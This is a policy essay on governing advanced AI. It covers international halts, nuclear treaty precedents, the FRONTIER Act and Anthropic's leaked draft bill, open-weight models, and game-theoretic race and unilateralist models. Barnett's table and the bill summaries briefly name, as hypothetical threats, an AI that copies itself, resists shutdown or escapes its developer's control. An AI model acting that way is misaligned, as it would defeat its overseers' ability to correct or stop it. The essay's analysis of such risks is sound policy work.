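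Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president could not simply impose such a plan. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and the Senate must consent to treaties. Scher and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing an agreement that starts with information sharing and adds restrictions as political support grows. That would be more feasible, but it would give companies more time to build the systems the agreement is meant to prevent.

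### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. Barnett, who also co-wrote the proposal for a halt, lists 15 developments that could stop them and judges how reversible each would be.

| Development | How it would weaken restraint | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips disappear from view | Smuggled or secret chips escape monitoring | With difficulty |
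| Chip production spreads | Governments have more factories to watch | With difficulty |
| Owners defeat the monitoring | Countries stop trusting the checks | Yes |
| Training spreads across small sites | Each site stays below the size limit | With difficulty |
| Algorithms improve | Dangerous models need fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| New methods replace current ones | Training compute no longer indicates danger | Almost impossible |
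| Research limits fail | Scientists move abroad or work secretly | With difficulty |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous model's weights get out | People can run it on a few chips | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous AI spreads by itself | It copies itself and resists shutdown | Almost impossible |
| Society depends on AI | Limits become costly and unpopular | With difficulty |
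| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against limits | Yes |
| Countries refuse inspections | None can trust the others to stop | Yes |
| Threats of punishment lack credibility | Countries expect to cheat safely | Yes |
| Geopolitics changes | War or new AI powers make agreement harder | With difficulty |

The most important threshold is the creation of a dangerous model, because training is much easier to control than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models, at about one terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can greatly speed up the development of a successor that could cause a catastrophe, even if the model could not cause one itself.

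That threshold may be close. Anthropic estimates a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, which shows that AI already helps its makers considerably, though helping researchers is different from replacing them. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so he recommends acting early. Governments could track chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it, keep chip production concentrated (partly through export controls), and make developers report what their models can do. None of this would stop companies from building AI now. Regulators who only wanted to slow or steer development would need much of the same information, so they could follow the advice without accepting the case for a halt.

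### The nuclear precedents

The United States tried to put atomic technology under international control in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, beginning with uranium mining, and no country could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first, and distrusted a system in which the Americans could usually count on a majority. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

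MacAskill's project could fail for a similar reason. China would have to stop its own frontier training and accept an institution in which the United States held most of the votes. Scher and colleagues avoid this by having the two countries lead jointly and stop together. But the United States would then have to give up its lead, which Finke puts at about seven months. In 1946 the United States would not give up its advantage until it was sure that other countries would comply. A workable agreement has to give China enough say without requiring the United States to give up more than it will accept, and neither proposal clearly does both.

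The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is a more encouraging precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. This is a good record for slowing the spread of a weapon, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their agreement could be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

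The treaty also let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so it is better evidence that the United States and China could bring other countries into an agreement than that they would restrain themselves. The American and Soviet arms reduction treaties are a closer precedent for that kind of restraint. Barnett points out that the two governments accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those agreements did not last. Russia suspended its participation in the latest one, New START, in 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

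### Cheating, withdrawal and an overpowerful institution

Inspectors would not need to find every chip, but even a small share left unfound could be a large number of chips. Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents were 10% to 15% of the world total at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimated, the missing 1.5% would be roughly 170,000 to 260,000 H100 equivalents. That is more than Barnett's figure for training a frontier model, though the chips would probably belong to many different owners. Astral Codex Ten reports the Plan A team's calculation that a country using its hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten that time. Secret military sites are even harder to check, since a country with nothing to hide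 may be unable to prove it without letting a rival inside.

A country might also leave openly, for example if its leaders came to suspect a secret project elsewhere and decided that building superintelligence themselves was the lesser risk. Scher and colleagues would keep existing chips in use so that people could still benefit from current AI, but a country that withdrew could then resume training quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories could delay it by a decade or more, but the losses would be much greater. The proposal relies instead on detecting a withdrawal early, imposing sanctions and, if those failed, directly disrupting the country's project.

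Finke's worry about an institution stronger than its members applies more to a joint project than to a halt, because the inspectorate enforcing a halt would have no AGI of its own. The Forethought series considers the possibility that the first AGI project could gradually become a world government. MacAskill's answer is to make the first agreement temporary, share the profits widely and promise non-members that the project will respect their sovereignty. The kill switches and divided weights would help enforce those promises to some extent, but they would protect the founders best because other countries would have no switch. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* claims that its model would be more inclusive and practical than one based on Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon.

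### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less than any of these plans require. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without the two leading AI powers could not stop either of them from building AGI.

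On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera (November 2026) in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain plans to pursue the compact while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both G20 members, so the compact could at least bring them into the same negotiation. Barnett also recommends disclosure and independent checks among the early steps, but a halt or a joint project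 would also need both countries to open their data centres to inspection.

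## The case for a few companies under government supervision

Supporters of this approach want private companies to build AGI while the state sets conditions and can stop a release. A halt or a joint project would need the United States and China to agree, whereas any legislature can start supervising the companies in its own country. Supporters also argue that competition would limit each company's power, and that a government with no model of its own would have less reason to excuse a dangerous one. They disagree mainly about how hard it should be for officials to stop a release.

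### From licences to emergency orders

In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, saw no need for a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

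That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Regulators would require developers to register and report, and would set safety standards and enforce them, possibly through licences. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to assess its dangers and let outside experts examine it.

A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, as with a new drug. If the regulator is unconvinced, or just slow, the model stays off the market. Belfield suggested that governments could enforce such a system by refusing to let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips unless it accepted supervision. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model bill to create a federal regulator with emergency powers over AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the bill in *RTFB*.

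Altman later turned against prior approval, telling senators in May 2025 that it would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. But in September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers above a compute threshold submit their models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would include classified tests, according to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

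American states also experimented with AI regulation, and their strictest bills failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the bills that became law required little beyond what companies already did. Legislators have mostly given up on licensing developers. The leading proposals of 2026 rely on disclosure and outside evaluation, with an emergency power to stop a model.

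### The main bill before Congress

The main frontier AI bill before Congress in autumn 2026 was the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft (American Action Forum, *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*).

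The two sponsors wanted different things. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to override state AI laws, according to the legal research group LawAI, and Trahan joined after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the discussion draft.

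The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's training compute. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
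- A very large frontier developer has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in that time. It must hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, which reports on its safety measures at least every six months.

The licensed evaluators would check whether a company follows its own plan and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, including risks from use inside the company. This standard is loose because a company can always predict enormous benefits. The bill requires the developer to answer each recommendation but not to follow it, though Commerce could make some corrections compulsory.

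Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's training, release or internal use, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending danger that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An evaluator that saw such a danger would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours.

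The secretary could first issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary judgment. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers later models trained largely on the suspended model's answers, so nobody could legally avoid the order through distillation.

With only an emergency power, developers would not need permission to release a model, so a release would go ahead unless officials acted. A model that failed its evaluation could also stay on the market if the danger was serious but not imminent. The emergency power would be weakest against open-weight models. A licence would be more useful for those models because the regulator would decide before the weights were uploaded.

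The evaluations would also start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules, and the largest developers could wait up to a year after it licensed the first evaluator, so the whole process could take 18 months or more. The evaluators might not yet know how to do the work, either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a federal plan from OpenAI depends on tests and auditing methods that do not yet exist, and the FRONTIER Act has the same problem.

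The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing AI models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

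### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

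The table compares the main designs.

| | 2023 licensing proposals | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers above a capability threshold | Developers above a compute threshold | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Frontier developers |
| Evaluator | Outside experts and auditors | Department of Energy | Licensed private evaluators, for the largest companies | Private evaluators that register with Commerce |
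| Who can block a model | The licensing agency | The government, until the developer submits the model for testing | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| What someone must show | The developer meets safety standards | The developer has taken part in testing | Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk to the court |

The draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly because officials would have to convince a judge before they could act. News coverage, including Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), emphasized the draft's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures.

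*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how hard it could be to block a dangerous model under Anthropic's draft bill. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, so Calvin thinks it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

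Safety groups also objected to the evaluators, who could certify themselves and whose standards Commerce could never set. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects the evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, escaped models and the automation of AI research.

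An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then said that congressional offices had asked what its published policy ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He acknowledged that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

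That answers only part of the criticism, since the most important objection was to the court procedure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, people reasonably take it as what the company is asking for. He had earlier concluded that Anthropic was more afraid that the government would use rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. The June shutdown gave Anthropic some reason for that fear.

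### Open global investment

These bills deal with safety but not with who owns AGI or profits from it. In his 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more private companies build AGI and that investors worldwide be able to buy their shares. The host country's government would set rules for responsible development, perhaps in partnership with the companies. He also calls for protection against expropriation, stronger corporate governance and whatever international agreements prove feasible.

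Bostrom compares his plan with a state project like the Manhattan Project and with international projects modelled on Intelsat or CERN, the European physics laboratory. He calls his plan very imperfect but prefers it because he thinks it is more inclusive, easier to set up and better suited to the interests of those involved. Under the plan, a pension fund in Brazil or a government in Africa could own part of the company without first negotiating a treaty. Countries with a share in the profits might also have less reason to sabotage the leading company or race against it.

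But owning shares does not necessarily bring much control. Investors around the world can already buy shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, and in Meta, but the founders of both companies hold special shares with extra votes. Without limits on such arrangements, foreign shareholders could receive dividends and still have no say over whether an AI system is released. Rich countries would also own most of the shares unless someone bought some for the poor. And shareholders might prefer profit to caution.

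The promise not to expropriate would be hardest to enforce once a company had built AGI, when investors would need it most. The host government could tax away the profits or seize the company, and other countries might be too weak to object. MacAskill's international project has a similar problem, which he tries to solve by giving the founders kill switches and parts of the model weights. Investors under Bostrom's plan would depend on courts and on the host government's concern for its reputation. Still, his plan would give foreigners more than a purely national project would, and it could start from companies that already exist.

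### Could regulation protect the largest companies?

Smaller developers and supporters of open models have long feared that the leading companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The fixed costs of compliance can also keep out competitors, even if no one intends them to. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of the budget of a company spending $10 billion on AI, but a fifth of the budget of a start-up spending $100 million.

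Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, answered Anderljung and colleagues in the July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that, as with a computer, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe in every use. He concluded that strict licensing would therefore leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies and governments. He wanted to regulate how people use AI instead.

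Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the business AI company Cohere, made the same complaint in September 2026. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the large companies that want to write them a "cartel". His main example is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 American regulators recognised three firms whose ratings counted under their rules, but never published how another firm could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. They were paid by the companies whose debt they graded, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

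Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez criticises, so he has an interest too. But the comparison shows a real danger in the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would choose their own evaluators from a government list, and if Commerce licensed only a few, they could become as complacent as the rating agencies. Anthropic's draft would make it easy to become an evaluator, but would encourage the cheap audits that Bullock expects.

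The FRONTIER Act has some protection against a repeat of the rating agencies' history. Commerce would have to publish its licensing requirements and let the public comment on them first, and Congress's auditors would report every year on how many evaluators there were and how independent they remained. Having Commerce assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers would be safer still, because an evaluator would then have no reason to please the company it was examining.

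Size thresholds are the best answer to the cost problem. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, says it concerns only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A start-up that trained only small models would have no duties under the bill. Belfield expects compliance to cost little compared with a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford and which they attempt once or twice a year. The bill is less clear about small companies that adapt large open-weight models. Because it counts the original training run as well as later changes, some of them might cross the threshold without training a large model themselves.

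Thresholds can also let dangerous models through. The Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, smaller models could become as dangerous as those above the threshold, yet escape the bill entirely. Commerce should be able to apply the bill to a smaller model if tests showed that it was as dangerous as a larger one. Developers would be less certain which rules applied to them, but the bill would cover the danger it is meant to address.

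### Could officials gain too much power?

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies but have put few clear limits on the government's power to punish them. He fears for constitutionally protected expression because an administration that can take a model offline could threaten its developer over answers it dislikes, and the developer might give in without a formal order.

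This danger exists even without a law. The June order restricted foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to avoid breaking it. American Action Forum treats the episode as evidence that companies and officials face uncertainty when no statute sets out how the government may act. Without such a statute, the White House is relying on measures such as Executive Order 14409 and a voluntary accord with leading companies.

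The FRONTIER Act would limit officials' power to restrict frontier models in an emergency. An order would have to give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The danger cited could not be information that people can already find elsewhere, which would make it harder to use the power against unwelcome speech. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text applies this limit even to the president and lets developers sue if officials ignore it.

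This protection has two large gaps. An official could try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as espionage. And until the secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Commerce Department would run it. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could do as much damage and expire before any court could examine the evidence.

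Anthropic's draft would close the second gap by requiring court approval before a suspension, but a dangerous model could stay in use while Commerce prepared its case. Congress could instead let the secretary suspend a model immediately and require a judge to approve the suspension within days. A federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar limit on suspensions would let the government act quickly and still give the developer an independent hearing well before the 45 days were up.

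## The case for many developers

A licensing agency, a treaty or a merged project would limit who may build or release powerful AI. Some people fear those limits more than they fear having many developers. They want many companies, universities and countries to build AI, and many of the models to have open weights. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* calls this a multipolar world, as opposed to a unipolar one in which a single project dominates. The essay, from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, argues that people have neglected the dangers of a unipolar world. It does not claim that a multipolar world would certainly be safer.

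Open weights spread the use of AI more than its development. A hospital that downloads a model can adapt it and run it without asking anyone, but it still depends on the company that paid for the original training. The case for openness is therefore mainly about who decides how people use AI, and only partly about the number of developers.

### What open models offer their users

In September 2026 the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The lowest price of a model about as good as GPT-4 had fallen roughly sixtyfold in 45 months. Better chips and algorithms probably explain much of that fall, but open weights also limit what a developer can charge, because other companies can host the same model for less. Prices can still rise, as when DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output in August.

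Many American companies have adopted Chinese open models because they cost less, as Marshall (2026) notes in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. These figures exclude people who use OpenAI or Anthropic directly.

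Users can also keep an open model. The chief executive of the American start-up Reflection AI said, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Guillaume Lample, chief scientist of the French developer Mistral, says companies can build their cybersecurity defences on an open model without fearing that its developer will suddenly withdraw it (Ortiz, *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, 2026). The June order against Anthropic gave customers a reason to worry about this, whereas downloaded weights would have kept working.

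Reflection and Mistral sell open models in competition with larger closed companies, so they have an interest in the argument. Meta's position is more mixed. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta defends "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home", and the model runs on two desktop Apple computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training and says it met the thresholds for release in Meta's own safety framework. But Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

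The licence restricts users too. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that a company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta. Everyone else must accept a policy on permitted uses, and the terms also cover the model's outputs and any model derived from it. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so users can change these models but could not rebuild them.

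### How a wide field could make AI safer

Outsiders often find faults that a developer's own testers missed. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that a large public tries things with a model that no internal team would think of, and argues that developers should therefore open their models earlier. Outside researchers who have the weights can also study how a model works inside. Models of unrelated design could check each other's work, since they would be less likely to share a flaw or to collude. The drawback of open models is that people may go on using a faulty copy they downloaded, whereas a developer can repair a closed model for everyone.

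Having a variety of AI models limits the damage from a flaw in any one of them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If thousands of products depended on one AI model, an attacker could use a single weakness in it against all of them.

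Having many developers would also prevent any one body from deciding what values AI systems hold. A government or company with the only AGI could build its own views on politics or religion into a system that everyone had to use, and those views might become permanent. Mozilla describes smaller groups that have already made AI for their own purposes. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and released the weights, data and code. But these projects are far from AGI, and a community that adapts someone else's frontier model inherits many of its developer's choices.

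Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that society should prepare to absorb harm from AI, an approach they call resilience, instead of trying to keep control of powerful AI among a few. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. A model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse would either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Similarly, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI.

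Resilience works best when shocks are small. When developers release slightly better models every few months, defenders can adjust after each one. If governments kept powerful AI secret and it then leaked, everyone would face a large jump in capabilities at once. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and warn that the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". They recommend using any delay to strengthen defences.

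The argument for openness depends on strong defences as well as open models, but so far the models have arrived much faster, which weakens the case. Its proponents themselves find that governments have done little to pay for resilience, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies remain poorly defended.

This argument also assumes that AI will keep improving and spreading gradually. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this and denies that advanced AI would spread slowly through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but they concede that if they are wrong, promoting open models could release an uncontrollable superintelligence. They therefore want governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI but accepts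 that their policies may be right, because slowing down defenders is most dangerous when attackers are improving fast. It also argues that the United States and its allies should keep control of AI's direction, which is hard to reconcile with releasing model weights to everyone.

### A race with more teams

Opponents of having many developers argue that competition makes developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this argument mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

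A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of n teams knows its own capability or any rival's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams mean more risk because each is less likely to win with its precautions intact, and so expects to lose less by cutting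 them.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table shows the risk of disaster under all three formulas when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 90% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 90% |

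Knowledge of other teams' capabilities raises the risk most when there are few teams. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team sees how close the next one is and cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3, it would choose a safety level of 0.3 and run a 70% risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, strong teams can be careful and still have a good chance of winning, but weak teams take risks because they would otherwise probably lose.

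This result is awkward for supporters of openness, since a developer that publishes its weights shows its rivals how far it has got. The reports that the FRONTIER Act would require with each new model could have a similar effect. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology can build trust, and enmity strongly affects the risk in their model. With five teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%, while removing two teams cuts it only to 33%.

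Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, if μ is 6 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

The model leaves out most of the benefits that supporters of having many developers expect. No rival can expose or correct the one winner's mistakes. A team running alone would have no reason to skimp on safety, so the model assumes that a monopoly is perfectly safe, and it leaves out any harm from the monopoly's power. In the discussion *AI Arms Race*, readers objected that an AI may need some safety to work at all, and one suggested adding a government regulator. The model is good evidence that rivalry can make careful people take risks they would rather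 avoid, but it can't show how large those risks are in the AI industry.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers who cared only about the common good could still be dangerous in large numbers. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member acts only if the action seems good for the world, but their judgments contain random errors. If the action is harmful, most members will see that and hold back, but the one who most overestimates its value will go ahead. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

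In the mathematical version, each of N people estimates the action's true value, V, with an independent error. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead with a harmful action is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, this chance is 16% with one person, about 50% with four, and 97% with twenty.

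Suppose each AI developer has a 2% chance of misjudging a model and releasing something disastrous, and the developers' mistakes are independent. With five developers, the chance that all of them avoid the mistake is 0.98⁵, so the risk of at least one disaster is about 10%. With twenty developers, it is about 33%. This calculation fits open-weight models well, because one upload is enough to release a model and nobody can reverse it.

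The totals fall if developers tend to make the same mistakes. If they all judged every model identically, the risk would stay at 2% however many there were. Suppose instead that half of each developer's risk comes from an error they all share, such as a faulty safety test, and half from errors of its own. The total is then about 6% for five developers and 19% for twenty. Full independence is unrealistic, because developers share methods and some train their models on answers from each other's models. But shared errors could also make a failure worse, because twenty developers who trusted the same faulty test could release twenty dangerous models, and none could warn the others.

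The calculated risk depends on how many risky decisions are made, regardless of who makes them. One company that made twenty releases, each with an independent 2% chance of disaster, would also create a 33% risk. Merging developers reduces the risk only if the merged project makes fewer dangerous releases or judges each one better.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as sharing information before anyone acts or demanding stronger evidence. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and in a group of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. A developer about to post its model's weights could likewise ask why others with similar models haven't posted theirs. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that sufficiently rational people would allow for the curse, though many treat it as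 a flaw in any group. AI companies are unlikely to be that cautious, since they lose customers by holding back.

In the working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), the same three philosophers recommend deferring to laws and customs that take the decision away from individuals. For AI, that supports a common authority over dangerous releases more than it supports having few developers. Twenty companies could train models while one regulator decided which weights anyone could publish. The regulator would make mistakes too, but one company's optimism would no longer be enough to cause a disaster.

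The curse also works in reverse when every member of a group can veto an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group will reject too many good ideas. A rule requiring many governments' consent before any release would have this fault. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticizes people's tendency to bring up the curse to stop someone else from acting. The criticism is fair for reversible actions, since a useful model may reach the public only because one developer disagreed with the rest. It is much weaker for a release that could kill many people.

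### When many people can build AGI

The curse concerns developers who mean well, but in the scenario that Bergal described in 2020, so many people can build unsafe AGI that some of them will not mean well. Bergal thought this most likely if unsafe AGI was much easier to build than safe AGI and individuals gained access to much more computing power. Laboratories would find it hard to become secretive, because researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Even if a careful laboratory built safe AGI first, its system might not protect the world from later, unsafe ones. Bergal concluded that catastrophe was much more likely if more than a small number of well-funded groups could build AGI, and suggested investing heavily in security and secrecy.

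Computing power has spread enough that two desktop computers can run Meta's open model, but few people could train such a model. For now, the world Bergal describes is more likely to come about because someone releases or loses the weights of a dangerous model and other people modify it.

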